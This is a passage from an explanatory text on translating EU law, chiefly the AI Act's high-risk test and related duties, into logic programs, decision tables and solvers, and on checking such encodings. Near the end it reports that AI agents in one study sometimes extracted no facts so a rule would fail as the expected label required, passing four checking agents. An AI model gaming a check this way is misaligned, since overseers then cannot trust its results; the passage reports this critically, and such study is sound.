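Descriptions in this vocabulary can also be used in automatic compliance checks. *DAOnt* (Leyva-Sánchez, Linde and colleagues, 2025) combines the vocabulary with two others to describe data-sharing under the EU Data Act, which gives users access to data from their connected products. In one of its six test scenarios, the owner of a smartwatch requests its health data and the manufacturer provides none. A query over the recorded facts is meant to find such violations. If the query only looks for a request without a matching delivery, it will also flag a manufacturer that sent the data but failed to record it.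 The Act also requires delivery "without undue delay", so even with a complete record, someone would have to decide whether a delay was undue.

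## Encoding conditions and duties as logic

After sorting a tool's items, an encoder has to write their conditions in a form that a program can evaluate. The best-known model for this work is forty years old. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986), Marek Sergot and five colleagues at Imperial College London translated a large part of the 1981 Act into Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of facts and rules. The first rule came out roughly like this:

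a person is a British citizen if the person was born in the United Kingdom AND the birth came after the Act took effect AND a parent was (a British citizen OR settled in the United Kingdom) at the time

To answer a question about someone, the program works backwards from the conclusion to the facts it needs. It prompts the user for any that are missing and can list the rules it applied.

The experiment showed that a statute can be close to a program if it mainly defines who has a status. It also showed that translating such a statute one sentence at a time doesn't work. Later sections of the Act treat people differently depending on how they became citizens, so the team had to revise the early rules to record the section and the date. The team wrote no rules for some terms, such as "good character", and the program instead prompted the user to say whether the person had it.

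Negation caused a less obvious problem, because Prolog treats any statement it cannot prove as false. This suits the Act's provision on abandoned babies, who count as children of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". In a compliance program it can do harm, because a company that has not yet answered a question about profiling would count as one that does not profile anyone.

### The high-risk test as a formula

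Article 6 of the AI Act also defines a status, so it lends itself to the same treatment. An encoder has to use the amended text, which appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The test needs five inputs:

- P: the AI system is a product under one of the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product.
- T: that product needs a third-party conformity assessment.
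- A: the system's use is on the Annex III list.
- F: the system profiles people.
- D: at least one of the four exemption conditions in Article 6(3) holds.

On one reading, the whole article then comes down to a single line:

high-risk = (P AND T) OR (A AND (F OR NOT D))

(On the other reading of Article 6(3), D is not enough, because the system must also pose no significant risk in fact.)

The brackets in the formula follow the wording closely. Article 6(3) is an exception only to the Annex III route, so D appears only on that side. A recruitment tool that meets an exemption condition is still high-risk if it is also a safety component of a product that needs outside assessment. F only cancels the exemption, so software that profiles people for a purpose outside Annex III does not become high-risk because of the profiling.

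The Digital Omnibus left the Annex III route alone, so the formula keeps its shape, but it narrowed T to assessments that the law requires at least partly for health and safety reasons, and it redefined the safety components in P. The change to P is harder to encode. In the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, the exclusion for convenience and performance functions is paragraph 1a of Article 6, and the exception for dangerous failures is paragraph 1b. Three more inputs capture this:

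- G: the component's purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety.
- H: its failure would endanger health and safety.
- C: its only uses are convenience, performance and the like.

safety component = (G OR H) AND NOT (C AND NOT H)

This simplifies to H OR (G AND NOT C). A component whose purpose is to reduce safety risks cannot be there solely for convenience, so C is false whenever G is true. The expression then reduces to G OR H, which is the Act's new definition of a safety component. Paragraph 1a therefore changes no result, unless H means something different there than in the definition.

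The definition of a safety component covers danger to "persons or property", while paragraph 1b mentions only "health and safety". Suppose an AI system tunes a gas boiler to save fuel, and the worst it can do is let the pipes freeze and flood an empty house. The definition seems to include this system, paragraph 1a excludes it, and paragraph 1b may or may not include it again. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes safety components as systems that could affect "persons or property", which suggests that the boiler software counts. An encoder who includes it should record that choice as an interpretation.

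### Two tools in the formula

The company that sells the sorting software also sells a small program that finds duplicate files among job applications. Neither product is part of a boiler, a lift or any other product covered by Annex I.

| Input | CV-screening tool | Deduplication tool |
|---|---|---|
| P: product or safety component | No | No |
| T: third-party assessment | No | No |
| A: use listed in Annex III | Yes | Yes |
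| F: profiles people | Yes | No |
| D: exemption condition holds | No | Yes |
| Result | High-risk | Not high-risk |

A is straightforward for the CV-screening tool, because *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) puts software that screens CVs and ranks candidates under point 4(a) of Annex III. The tool profiles applicants because it evaluates them personally, and that makes it high-risk whatever the value of D. D would give the same result, because under the Commission's draft guidelines, as the law firm Cuatrecasas summarises them, a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation is not merely preparatory.

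The deduplication tool is not high-risk because recital 53 of the Act lists detecting duplicates among many applications as an example of a narrow procedural task. That would change if a developer added a column that labels anyone who has applied five times "less selective". The tool would still find duplicates, so D would stay the same, but it would also evaluate a personal characteristic. F would then become "yes", making the tool high-risk.

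A program should return more than the last row of the table. The deduplication tool is exempt from the high-risk requirements, but its provider still has to document the assessment and register the system. A general office program that happens to find duplicate files differs only in A. It is also not high-risk, but its provider has neither duty.

A high-risk classification also doesn't trigger Articles 9 to 15 by itself. Article 2 excludes AI developed solely for scientific research from the Act. For products in Section B of Annex I, which now includes machinery, it applies only a few articles even when P and T are both true. An encoder therefore needs one scope test before the formula and another between the formula's result and the duties.

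### Legal judgements in the inputs

As in the questionnaires, most of the inputs are legal conclusions. T is the closest to a fact, since someone who knows the product law can look it up. A depends on the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines by what the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A program can search those documents for "recruitment", but a person has to decide whether software sold to staffing agencies for "managing incoming documents" is really a recruitment tool. F depends on the GDPR's definition of profiling, and D depends on words that need interpretation, such as "narrow" and "preparatory".

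Official examples can help with such inputs. Article 6(5) required the Commission to publish guidelines with a comprehensive list of examples by 2 February 2026. The Commission published a draft on 19 May, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (European Commission, 2026). In *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, Angene (2026) advises employers that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences employment decisions, even when a human makes the final one. The guidelines are not binding (European Commission, 2026), but an encoder can still store the closest official example beside each answer, so that a reviewer can see what the person answering had in mind.

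The formula also shows which missing answers matter. Suppose A is "yes" and the product route does not apply. The system is then high-risk if F is "yes" or D is "no", whatever the other answer is. The result can remain open only when neither holds, for example when an exemption condition is met but nobody knows whether the system profiles people. The program should then return "unknown" and name the missing fact. A Prolog program in the style of the 1986 experiment would instead conclude that the system is not high-risk. Constraint solvers, which search for values that satisfy a set of formulas, can avoid this mistake. In *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance*, Hsia, Yu and Jiang (2026) have a language model write the formulas and leave every unstated fact open.

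The list of exemption conditions should be easy to edit because the Commission can add or delete conditions in Article 6(3) by delegated act, and can change the uses in Annex III. An encoder who writes D as four separate conditions, each with its own source, can add a fifth without changing the formula.

### Why a duty is not an ordinary condition

Definitions like Article 6 work well as plain if-then statements, but duties do not. The rule about declaring accuracy, for instance, seems easy to write:

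if the system is high-risk, then its instructions declare its accuracy

In ordinary logic, this is a claim about how things are. If the sorting software is high-risk and its instructions contain no figure, the claim is false and the program's statements contradict one another. Worse, if the figure is missing and the software has not yet been classified, a reasoner can infer from the rule that the software is not high-risk, so a company could leave the high-risk class by breaking the rules for it.

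A duty therefore needs its own operator. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, writes O(x) for "x is obligatory". The rule becomes "if the system is high-risk, then O(its instructions declare its accuracy)". A company breaches the rule when O(x) holds but x is false, and the rule stays true despite the breach. A prohibition is an obligation not to do something, and an act is permitted if there is no obligation to refrain from it.

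Lawniczak (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, read the Act several times to find which of these operators are needed to encode it. Obligations usually appear as "shall", prohibitions as "shall not", and permissions as "may" or "is empowered to". The match is not perfect, as Lawniczak notes. In Article 6, for example, a system "shall be considered" high-risk, which defines a status, not a duty. A program that turned every "shall" into an obligation would misread this article, and the rest of the classification depends on it.

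Permissions can also be mistaken for duties. Article 4a lets deployers, and providers of systems that are not high-risk, process sensitive data to correct bias, but it expressly does not oblige them to look for bias. A check that failed a company for having no bias study under this provision would therefore be wrong. The check should apply only if the company processed sensitive data for this purpose, and should then test whether it met all six safeguards, which include deleting the data once it has corrected the bias.

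### Exceptions and deadlines

Lawyers rarely write a rule with all its exceptions inside it. They write a general rule, then an exception, and sometimes an exception to the exception. Defeasible logic keeps that structure by letting one rule defeat another. The Annex III route takes three rules and a ranking:

- Rule 1: if A, then high-risk.
- Rule 2: if A and D, then not high-risk.
- Rule 3: if A and F, then high-risk.
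- Rule 2 defeats rule 1, and rule 3 defeats rule 2.

For the deduplication tool, rules 1 and 2 both apply, and rule 2 overrides rule 1. After the developer adds the "less selective" column, rule 3 also applies and reverses the result. These answers match the formula's, but each rule now corresponds to one passage of the Act, so a lawyer can check the rules one by one. The ranking needs as much care as the brackets did. If an encoder adds a rule for regulated products and forgets to rank it above rule 2, the two can conflict. In most defeasible logics, no conclusion then follows, which at least alerts the encoder to the missing ranking.

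Exceptions can mislead an encoder about which provision a company has broken. Leyva-Sánchez and colleagues designed their encoding of the Data Act to find companies that "violated" Article 8(6) by refusing to share data without claiming trade secrecy. But Article 8(6) only exempts trade secrets from a duty to share, so a company cannot violate it. A company that refuses without good reason breaks the duty to share, and the program's report should cite that duty.

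Deadlines add another difficulty, since the right answer can change without any new action by the company. Under the AI Act, for example, each police use of live facial recognition needs prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority. In a justified emergency the police may start without it, if they request it "without undue delay, at the latest within 24 hours". If officers switch the system on without authorisation at 09:00 on Monday, they must request it by 09:00 on Tuesday at the latest.

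| Time | Event | Status of the 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | System starts, no request | Pending |
| Tuesday 08:00 | Still no request | Pending |
| Tuesday 09:01 | Still no request | Not met |

Without a "pending" status, the program would report a breach as soon as the system started. It must also be able to revise earlier conclusions, because the emergency exception depends on something that happens later. The use looks lawful on Monday, but by Tuesday morning the condition for starting early has failed, and the police have used the system without the authorisation they needed. The 24 hours are only an outer limit, so a request after 20 hours might already be an undue delay. If the authority refuses, the police must immediately stop using the system and delete the data and results.

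### Duties that arise from a breach

Some duties arise when someone has failed to meet another duty. Logicians call these contrary-to-duty obligations. For example, Article 16 requires providers to ensure that their high-risk systems comply with the Act. If a provider considers, or has reason to consider, that a system it has sold does not comply, Article 20 requires it to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate.

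Standard deontic logic, the simplest system with an O operator, handles such duties badly. Lawniczak sets the example out in a form that goes back to the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. In a slight variant of that version, the sorting software has a fault and four statements hold:

1. The software ought to comply.
2. If the software does not comply, the company ought to correct it.
3. It ought to be the case that, if the software complies, the company does not correct it.
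4. The software does not comply.

Statements 1 and 3 together imply that the company ought not to correct the software, while statements 2 and 4 imply that it ought to. Standard deontic logic does not allow both, so the encoding is inconsistent. In ordinary logic, any conclusion follows from an inconsistency, so the program could "prove" that the company must recall every product it has ever sold.

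Putting the whole of statement 2 under the "ought" removes the contradiction, but the statement no longer imposes a duty. It becomes "it ought to be the case that, if the software does not comply, the company corrects it". In this logic, something ought to be the case if it is true in every ideal situation. The software complies in all of those situations, so any sentence that begins "if the software does not comply" is trivially true there. The statement would still be true if it ended with "the company hides the fault" instead of "the company corrects it".

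The contradiction depends on statement 3, which is too strong. Lawniczak concedes in a footnote that "need not" may be a better reading than "must not". It surely is as a matter of law, because Article 20 doesn't forbid anyone to improve software that already complies. With "need not", the statements are consistent. A smaller problem remains if the appropriate correction is a recall, because under the logic the two duties together imply the unwanted conclusion that the company ought to have compliant software and recall it.

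The remedy that Lawniczak adopts is dyadic deontic logic, in the version by José Carmo and Andrew Jones. Its obligations have two parts, the thing to be done and the circumstances in which to do it:

O(the company corrects the software, given that the software does not comply)

In this logic, the duty to correct a fault holds if, among the situations where the software has a fault, the company corrects it in the best ones. The duty to comply concerns a wider set of situations, so the two duties no longer conflict. The company ought to have sold compliant software and, since it did not, ought to correct it now.

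Lawniczak separately discusses another complication in the wording of Article 20. The trigger is whether the provider believes or has reason to believe that the software has a fault, not whether it has one, which gives four cases.

| | Company has reason to think the software does not comply | Company has no such reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software complies | Duty to act under Article 20, no breach of Article 16 | No duty to act |
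| Software does not comply | Breach of Article 16 and duty to act under Article 20 | Breach of Article 16, no duty to act yet |

An encoding that used the fault itself as the trigger would be wrong in the upper left and lower right cells. It would mark a company as compliant after it ignored a credible warning, because the warning later proved mistaken, and would mark a company as in breach for failing to correct a fault it could not have suspected. The right input is evidence of what the company knew, such as dated complaints or test results.

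The party that has to act may also differ from the one that broke the rule. Under Article 36, if an approved testing body no longer meets its requirements, the authority that approved it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the approval. An encoding therefore needs to specify who must carry out each duty.

Lawniczak tested parts of this in Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking proofs. Encoding Article 5 worked in standard deontic logic, and encoding a selection of breach-triggered duties worked in dyadic deontic logic. In both cases, automatic tools could confirm correct conclusions and find counterexamples to wrong ones. A richer logic that also covered time and the actions of particular people was less practical, because the search tool found no example satisfying all the axioms. The experiments left out beliefs, exceptions and vague terms. They show that existing software can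 reason about such duties, but not yet about all the features combined in a single sentence of Article 20.

### What each language is good for

An encoder does not have to write everything in the most powerful logic. For classification, a decision table is usually enough. Decision Model and Notation (DMN), a technical standard of the industry consortium Object Management Group, defines such tables precisely enough for software to run them. The Annex III route takes four rows, in which a dash means that the input does not matter:

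| A: listed use | F: profiles people | D: exemption condition | Result for this route |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | – | Not high-risk |
| Yes | Yes | – | High-risk |
| Yes | No | Yes | Not high-risk, but document and register |
| Yes | No | No | High-risk |

The rows cover four, two, one and one of the eight possible combinations, so every case matches exactly one row. Software can check this, and a lawyer can read the table without training. But DMN has no built-in way to represent obligations or breaches, and a long chain of exceptions would need many rows.

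Catala is a programming language for statutes, developed in France by lawyers and computer scientists working together. The programmer copies the law into the file and writes the code for each article directly below it, so changes in the law are easy to trace. A general rule can have exceptions, and the program stops with an error if two exceptions of equal rank apply at once. Catala works best for amounts and entitlements. When Denis Merigoux and colleagues presented the language in 2021, they encoded French family benefits and found a bug in the official implementation. Catala would suit the AI Act's limits on fines, which are the higher of a fixed sum and a share of turnover for most companies, and the lower of the two for small and medium-sized ones.

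Defeasible deontic logic combines ranked rules with obligations. Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo added an operator for chains of duties, in which a second duty comes into force if someone breaks the first:

comply, otherwise correct

This is a compact way to write the relationship between Articles 16 and 20. But in such a chain, meeting the second duty normally makes up for breaking the first, and nothing in Article 20 gives the second duty that effect. A company that recalls its faulty software has met the second duty but still broken the first, so the program should report both. Few lawyers can read this notation, so such mistakes are hard to catch.

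LegalRuleML is an XML format, standardised by the consortium OASIS, for storing legal rules and passing them between programs. It can record whether a rule is an obligation, a permission or a prohibition, when the rule applies, which other rules it overrides and which text it comes from. Separate software is needed to do the reasoning. According to Leyva-Sánchez and colleagues, few people use LegalRuleML outside specialised rule-based systems.

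SHACL, a W3C standard, checks whether structured data has the required form. It could require every record of a high-risk system to contain an accuracy figure, a named metric and a date. SHACL suits the items that concern facts and documents. But a missing value normally counts as a violation, so the encoder has to treat a missing accuracy figure as "unknown" if it might be in another file.

| Language | Exceptions | Duties and breaches | Typical use in the AI Act |
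|---|---|---|---|
| DMN | As extra rows | No | Is the system high-risk? |
| Catala | Built in | No | What is the highest possible fine? |
| Defeasible deontic logic | Built in, by ranking | Yes | What must a provider do after a fault? |
| LegalRuleML | Recorded, not applied | Recorded, not applied | Passing rules between programs |
| SHACL | As extra conditions | No | Is the record complete? |

A small company would probably get furthest with a decision table, a few SHACL checks, and hand-written rules for the handful of duties that follow a breach. Ordinary code is also an option. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (Singhal and Breaux, 2025) uses a language model to turn American data breach laws into Python objects that mark each rule as an obligation, permission or prohibition and link it to its exceptions.

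### DAPRECO, an encoding of the GDPR

The most ambitious encoding of a European data law is the DAPRECO knowledge base, from a project at the University of Luxembourg. Livio Robaldo and colleagues describe it in *Formalizing GDPR Provisions in Reified I/O Logic* (2020). It contains 966 rules: 271 obligations, 76 permissions and 619 rules that define when one thing counts as another. Nearly two thirds of the rules are definitions, which a checklist usually leaves unstated. The team stored the rules in LegalRuleML and took basic concepts, such as controller and personal data, from a separate vocabulary called PrOnto.

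The logic has two unusual features. "I/O" stands for input/output: a rule takes a situation as input and produces a duty as output, and it is never itself true or false. That avoids the backwards inference from a missing accuracy figure to "not high-risk". "Reified" means that each event gets a name of its own, as if it were a thing. A rule can then refer to a particular act of processing and add who carried it out, when, and on what basis. In this style, and much simplified, the GDPR's rule on proof of consent would look like this:

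if e is an act of processing AND c is the controller for e AND e relies on the consent of person d AND nobody has shown an exception, then O(c is able to demonstrate that d consented)

The last condition handles exceptions. An exception counts as absent until someone proves it, which resembles the British program's treatment of abandoned babies. This seems right for a duty on the controller, since a controller that wants to rely on an exception should have to show that it applies.

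Naming every event makes the rules precise but long, and even a short paragraph of the GDPR can become a page of XML. DAPRECO also leaves people to judge whether the GDPR's standards are met. If a rule requires "appropriate" security measures, the encoding contains a condition called something like "appropriate". The company with the sorting software could use DAPRECO to find out which duties depend on consent and how they connect. To run the rules, it would still have to connect its own records to several hundred concepts.

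### Degrees of truth

All these languages treat a condition as true, false or unknown. Some researchers prefer a number between 0 and 1. *T-Norm Operators for EU AI Act Compliance Classification* (Laabs, 2026) tests this with 14 rules from the AI Act and 1,035 descriptions of AI systems. The numbers express how certain it is that a factual condition holds, for example that a system makes decisions autonomously, rather than how far the system complies. A rule applies if its combined score is above 0.5.

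The study compared three t-norms, which are ways of combining the scores that generalise the logical AND. In one example, a traffic management system with an emergency override scores 0.93 for critical infrastructure, 0.88 for being a safety component and 0.61 for autonomous decisions.

| T-norm | Rule for two scores a and b | Score in the example | Accuracy on all 1,035 cases |
|---|---|---:|---:|
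| Łukasiewicz | a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative | 0.42 | 78.5% |
| Product | a × b | 0.499 | 81.2% |
| Gödel | The lower of a and b | 0.61 | 84.5% |

Only the Gödel t-norm classifies the traffic system as high-risk, which Laabs considers correct. Its lead comes mainly from 80 borderline cases, where it got 85% right, compared with 25% for Łukasiewicz and 35% for the product t-norm. In 8 cases it also classified a system too strictly, which the other two never did.

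These percentages measure agreement with labels from one person, Laabs, an engineer whose company makes the software. Laabs assigned all the labels without independent legal review and lists this as a limitation. It matters most in borderline cases, where the label depends on what one thinks the law requires. In an example about exam supervision, Laabs reasons that a moderate score on one condition is legally sufficient. The Gödel t-norm applies the same principle, so its result matches the label.

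The published rules also contain legal errors that no t-norm can fix. The rule on live biometric identification omits the condition that the use is for law enforcement, so it repeats the mistake of the TÜV Risk Navigator and would prohibit the football club's cameras. The rule on social scoring covers only public authorities, although the Act's ban has no such limit. For recruitment, the conditions are an employment context, recruitment or promotion, and an automated decision. If the sorting software scores 0.99, 0.98 and 0.30 on these because a recruiter makes the final choice, the three t-norms give 0.27, 0.29 and 0.30. The software is therefore not high-risk under any of them, but it is high-risk under the formula for Article 6. Laabs similarly attributes most errors to an incomplete set of rules and not to the choice of t-norm.

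Scores also depend on how finely an encoder divides a rule. If a rule has ten conditions and each is 93% certain, the product is 0.48 and the rule does not apply. If the encoder merges the same conditions into two, each still 93% certain, the product is 0.86 and the rule applies, although the law has not changed. The Gödel t-norm avoids this problem but ignores how many conditions are in doubt.

A company with dozens of AI systems could still use such scores to decide which ones a lawyer should look at first. But for any one system, "unknown, because nobody has established whether it profiles people" is more useful than a score of 0.42, since the company then knows what to ask its developers.

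## Checking an encoding against other readings and real decisions

Code can run without an error message and still misstate the law, because a computer checks only whether the code follows the grammar of its language. Australia's "robodebt" system, for example, automatically matched data and raised debts against people who seemed to have received too much welfare. Legal errors in the code led to hundreds of thousands of wrong debts and a class action settlement worth more than 1.8 billion Australian dollars, as Witt, Huggins and colleagues recount in *Encoding legislation* (2023).

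The same thing happens on a small scale when a language model writes the code. Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, had GPT-4 translate four legal statements into the logic behind DAPRECO. Three of the translations ran and looked right but encoded a different norm. Two put the obligation on the wrong people, and one of those had a comment describing the correct result, so a reviewer who trusted the comments would have approved it. The third used the wrong geometry to test compliance. GPT-4 is an old model and four statements are a tiny sample, so these results can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

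Close reading catches some of these mistakes. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) graded machine-written rules on six criteria: whether the rules covered the whole text, and whether each rule was well formed, had the right meaning, kept duties apart from permissions, had the right conditions and used clear names. In one example from an Australian telecoms code, a model wrote four rules on when a company may close a customer's complaint, such as when the customer consents. It left out the general ban to which those rules were exceptions, so a company that closed every complaint on arrival would have broken none of the encoded rules.

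To notice that gap, a reviewer has to think of a rule that isn't in the code. This is easier when the reviewer can compare the code against something, such as another person's encoding or a record of what officials and companies decided.

### Independent coders

In late 2020, Witt and colleagues paid three legally trained research assistants to encode parts of Australia's Copyright Act in a language based on defeasible deontic logic. In the first week, each worked alone on the exceptions for study, criticism, parody and news reporting. At the start of the second week they met for two hours and agreed on the key terms for a new set of provisions, then coded those alone. The researchers compared each pair of coders like this:

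similarity = terms (or rules) that both coders used ÷ average number of terms (or rules) per coder

| Average similarity | Week 1, no agreed terms | Week 2, agreed terms |
|---|---:|---:|
| Terms | 4.3% | 57.6% |
| Rules | 0% | 1.0% |
| Terms, after the researchers tidied names and syntax | 39.6% | 84.9% |
| Rules, after the same tidying | 16.9% | 38.7% |

Much of the first week's disagreement was therefore about names. Even with agreed terms, though, the coders wrote almost no identical rules. This result overstates their disagreement, because the measure compares text. For example, one coder handled the words "other than a computer program" with a NOT inside the rule, while another wrote a separate exception that defeats the general rule. The researchers consider both technically sound, but the measure counts them as different.

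Other differences affect who makes the legal decision. One coder had a single term for the purpose of "research or study". Another had eight, which separated research from study and covered, for instance, works produced by someone lecturing on a course. The single term leaves the user to decide what counts as study, while the eight terms settle part of that question in the code, possibly wrongly. Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2021), in their first report on the experiment, *Converting copyright legislation into machine-executable code*, attribute the differences between coders to this varying level of detail, the features of the coding language and the difficulty of interpreting statutes.

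Three coders are too few to generalise from, and the two weeks covered different provisions, so the second set may have been easier to name consistently. Still, the meeting takes only two hours, and without it a team can hardly tell a legal disagreement from a difference in naming.

Coders who settle on the same wrong definition at the meeting will all encode the same mistake. For example, if two coders agree beforehand on five facts for the AI Act's high-risk test, and none of them is "the system poses a significant risk", neither coder can encode the reading of Article 6(3) that depends on that fact. Coders should write down every term they argued about.

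### Finding every case on which two encodings differ

The formula for Article 6 used five yes/no facts: regulated product or safety component (P), third-party assessment (T), use listed in Annex III (A), profiling (F) and exemption condition met (D). It follows one of two readings of Article 6(3), called here the list reading. The other, the list-and-risk reading, needs a sixth fact, S, which is true if the system poses a significant risk.

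list reading: high-risk = (P AND T) OR (A AND (F OR NOT D))

list-and-risk reading: high-risk = (P AND T) OR (A AND (F OR NOT D OR S))

Six yes/no facts have 64 possible combinations, and a few lines of code can test them all. The two readings give different answers for three of them.

| P | T | A | F | D | S | List reading | List-and-risk reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Not high-risk | High-risk |
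| Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Not high-risk | High-risk |
| No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Not high-risk | High-risk |

The readings agree if any of the last four facts changes. A system outside Annex III doesn't need the exemption, one that profiles people can't qualify for it, and one that meets no condition doesn't qualify under either reading. If the system poses no significant risk, the extra requirement makes no difference. If P and T are both true, the system is high-risk as a product under either reading.

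The program that converts job applications and sometimes loses pages belongs in the first row, provided that a lost page counts as a significant risk. The third row can't occur, because T describes a regulated product and that row has none, but the code won't exclude it unless the encoder adds that T requires P. The share of combinations, about 5%, also doesn't show how often the dispute matters, because the first row could describe half the products of a company that sells only small tools to recruiters.

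Comparing readings in this way can also bring out one that nobody had written down. According to *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), systems listed in Annex III are high-risk "only where they pose a significant risk". The German regulator's slide had a similar test. An encoder who took such a sentence literally, and kept the separate provision on profiling, would write:

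risk-only reading: high-risk = (P AND T) OR (A AND (F OR S))

This reading differs from the list-and-risk reading on three other combinations, in which a listed system is harmless but meets none of the four conditions. It differs from the list reading on six. The sentence is surely meant as a summary, but a programmer who used it as the source would exempt systems that both other readings treat as high-risk.

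Trying every combination stops working as the number of facts grows. Thirty facts already have more than a billion combinations. A SAT solver, which is a constraint solver for yes/no facts, can find the disagreements without listing everything:

1. Ask the solver for any combination on which the two encodings differ.
2. Remove one fact at a time, and leave it out if the encodings still differ whatever its value.
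3. Save what remains as an edge case, block every combination it covers, and start again until the solver finds nothing.

Suppose the solver starts with the first row of the table. It can drop P, because the product route fails whenever T is false, but it must keep T and the other four facts. The saved edge case covers the first two rows. The next search returns the third row, where the solver can drop T, and no cases remain after that. A lawyer therefore has two short cases to review, and both raise the same legal question.

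Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, used this method on a larger scale. They had nine language models each encode ten EU provisions, including Article 5 of the AI Act and the GDPR's articles on lawful processing, erasure and automated decisions. This produced 90 encodings and 360 pairs of encodings of the same provision. Because the models had chosen different facts and levels of detail, Claude Opus 4.6 first matched the concepts that meant the same thing. The solver then compared the encodings in each pair, down to the most detailed concepts they shared.

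In 304 pairs, the encodings shared enough for a useful comparison, and about half of these pairs disagreed on at least one combination of facts. A single pair had up to 58,283 edge cases, though most were variants of a few underlying disagreements. Even among the quarter of pairs that shared the most, 58% differed somewhere.

The disagreement rate also varied by model, from 32% of pairs for Qwen 3.5 to 71% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Vernie and Grabmair warn against treating this as a ranking, since a model that disagrees with the others may be right. Each model also wrote only one encoding per provision, so a second attempt might have changed its rate. The models' only input was the provision, whereas a lawyer would have looked up the preamble, the definitions and any official guidelines. Some of the disagreements would probably disappear if the models had those too.

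Lawyers can't do much with a list of true and false values, so the researchers had a model turn 148 representative edge cases into short stories. In one, a company sells the police software that infers people's race from their faces. Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that do this, but exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Under four of the nine models' readings, the law enforcement clause is a separate exception, so the software is legal. Under four others, the exception also requires the police to have acquired the data lawfully, so the ban applies.

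Each reading also has human supporters. Vernie and Grabmair point out that the Commission's guidelines treat law enforcement as one example within a single exception, while civil society groups argue that the wording supports a narrower reading. In the encodings, the two readings differ by one operator. Gemini 3.1 Pro joined the parts of the exception with OR, and Claude Opus 4.6 joined them with AND. If AND makes law enforcement a condition of the entire exception, a photo archive that sorts its lawfully acquired pictures loses an exemption that the text seems to give it.

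A solver can find such a question, but someone with legal authority in the company has to answer it, and the program should store the answer with the reason for it. If nobody is willing to choose, the output should state the disputed condition, for example "high-risk only if Article 6(3) also requires the absence of significant risk".

### Mistakes that every encoding shares

The comparison has a blind spot because the solver checks only for differences, as another of the stories shows. A gym's contract limits its liability for injuries with a clause the manager made up during the sign-up meeting. Under the EU's directive on unfair contract terms, the clause can be unfair only if the customer did not individually negotiate it. To treat the clause as not negotiated, Kimi K2.5's encoding required both that the gym drafted it in advance and that the gym could not prove a negotiation. GLM-5.1's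 encoding accepted either condition, and the solver reported the difference.

Vernie and Grabmair agree with GLM-5.1 on that point. But when they read the two encodings, they found a mistake that comparing them could not have revealed, because both contained it. Each model had made drafting in advance part of the definition of a term that was "not individually negotiated". The directive gives it only as one situation in which a term always counts as not individually negotiated, and leaves room for others.

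Out-of-date law causes shared mistakes just as easily. If two people encode Article 6 from the text before the Digital Omnibus, both will misclassify some radio equipment, and the solver will still report that their encodings agree. The solver also can't detect when two lawyers use the same formula but disagree about what a "narrow procedural task" is, because it treats D only as true or false.

It therefore helps if the second encoder works from different material, such as the regulator's guidelines instead of the article, or has a different legal background. Two copies of the same language model with the same prompt are probably the weakest pair, since they will likely misread the text in the same way.

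### Where language models encode well and badly

Companies will want to use language models for this work, even though the models make mistakes, because people are slow at it. Horner and colleagues cite anecdotes from large projects that an experienced coder can encode only four or five pages of law a day. Two studies from 2026 suggest where the models need the most supervision.

In *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) had one AI agent write a story about a GDPR article, the facts of that story, and the article's rules in code. Four other agents scored the results, and the first agent revised its work until the average score reached 70 out of 100. Of the 400 samples that passed, human reviewers picked 120 that seemed clear, sorted them into good and bad cases, and had a legal expert review them again. Because the reviewers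 picked samples for clarity, the study describes kinds of error but can't supply an error rate.

The agents did well when a provision depends on a few explicit triggers. Article 20, for example, gives people a right to receive their data in a reusable format and take it to a competitor. In one story, a fitness app offers a departing customer only screenshots and PDFs. The encoding came out as follows, slightly shortened:

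right to portability = the customer requests it AND the data concern the customer AND the processing relies on consent or a contract AND the processing is automated, unless it would harm other people's rights

This rule correctly leaves out the app's refusal. The customer has the right whether or not the company respects it, and the refusal matters only later, in deciding whether there was a breach.

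A second encoding of Article 20 wrongly made a successful identity check a condition of the right, so a customer whose identity the company had not yet confirmed had no right. In law, the customer has the right even then, but the company may wait before handing over the data. A program with this mistake would close requests that it should have marked as pending.

Failing to separate the organisations' roles caused a more serious error. In another story, a manufacturer hires an outside health service to examine its machine operators, then asks for their anxiety scores and medication details for its personnel department. The GDPR lets health professionals process such data for occupational medicine. The agents applied that exception to the employer as well as the health service, and concluded that the personnel department could keep the scores. They should have checked separately whether the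 exception covered each organisation.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that the agents tended to weigh absolute rights against other interests, which the law does not allow. The agents also had trouble with duties that a company breaks by doing nothing. An encoder has to represent a missing notice as a fact of its own, and the agents often didn't. In one case, they had the right rules, but their facts described the existing, lawful design when the question was whether a planned redesign with pre-ticked consent boxes was lawful.

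All of these had passed the four checking agents. Some agents also worked backwards from the expected answer. When a story was labelled "false", the agent responsible for the facts sometimes extracted none, so that the rule failed as required. A human reviewer should therefore check the facts as well as the result, especially when the result matches expectations for no visible reason.

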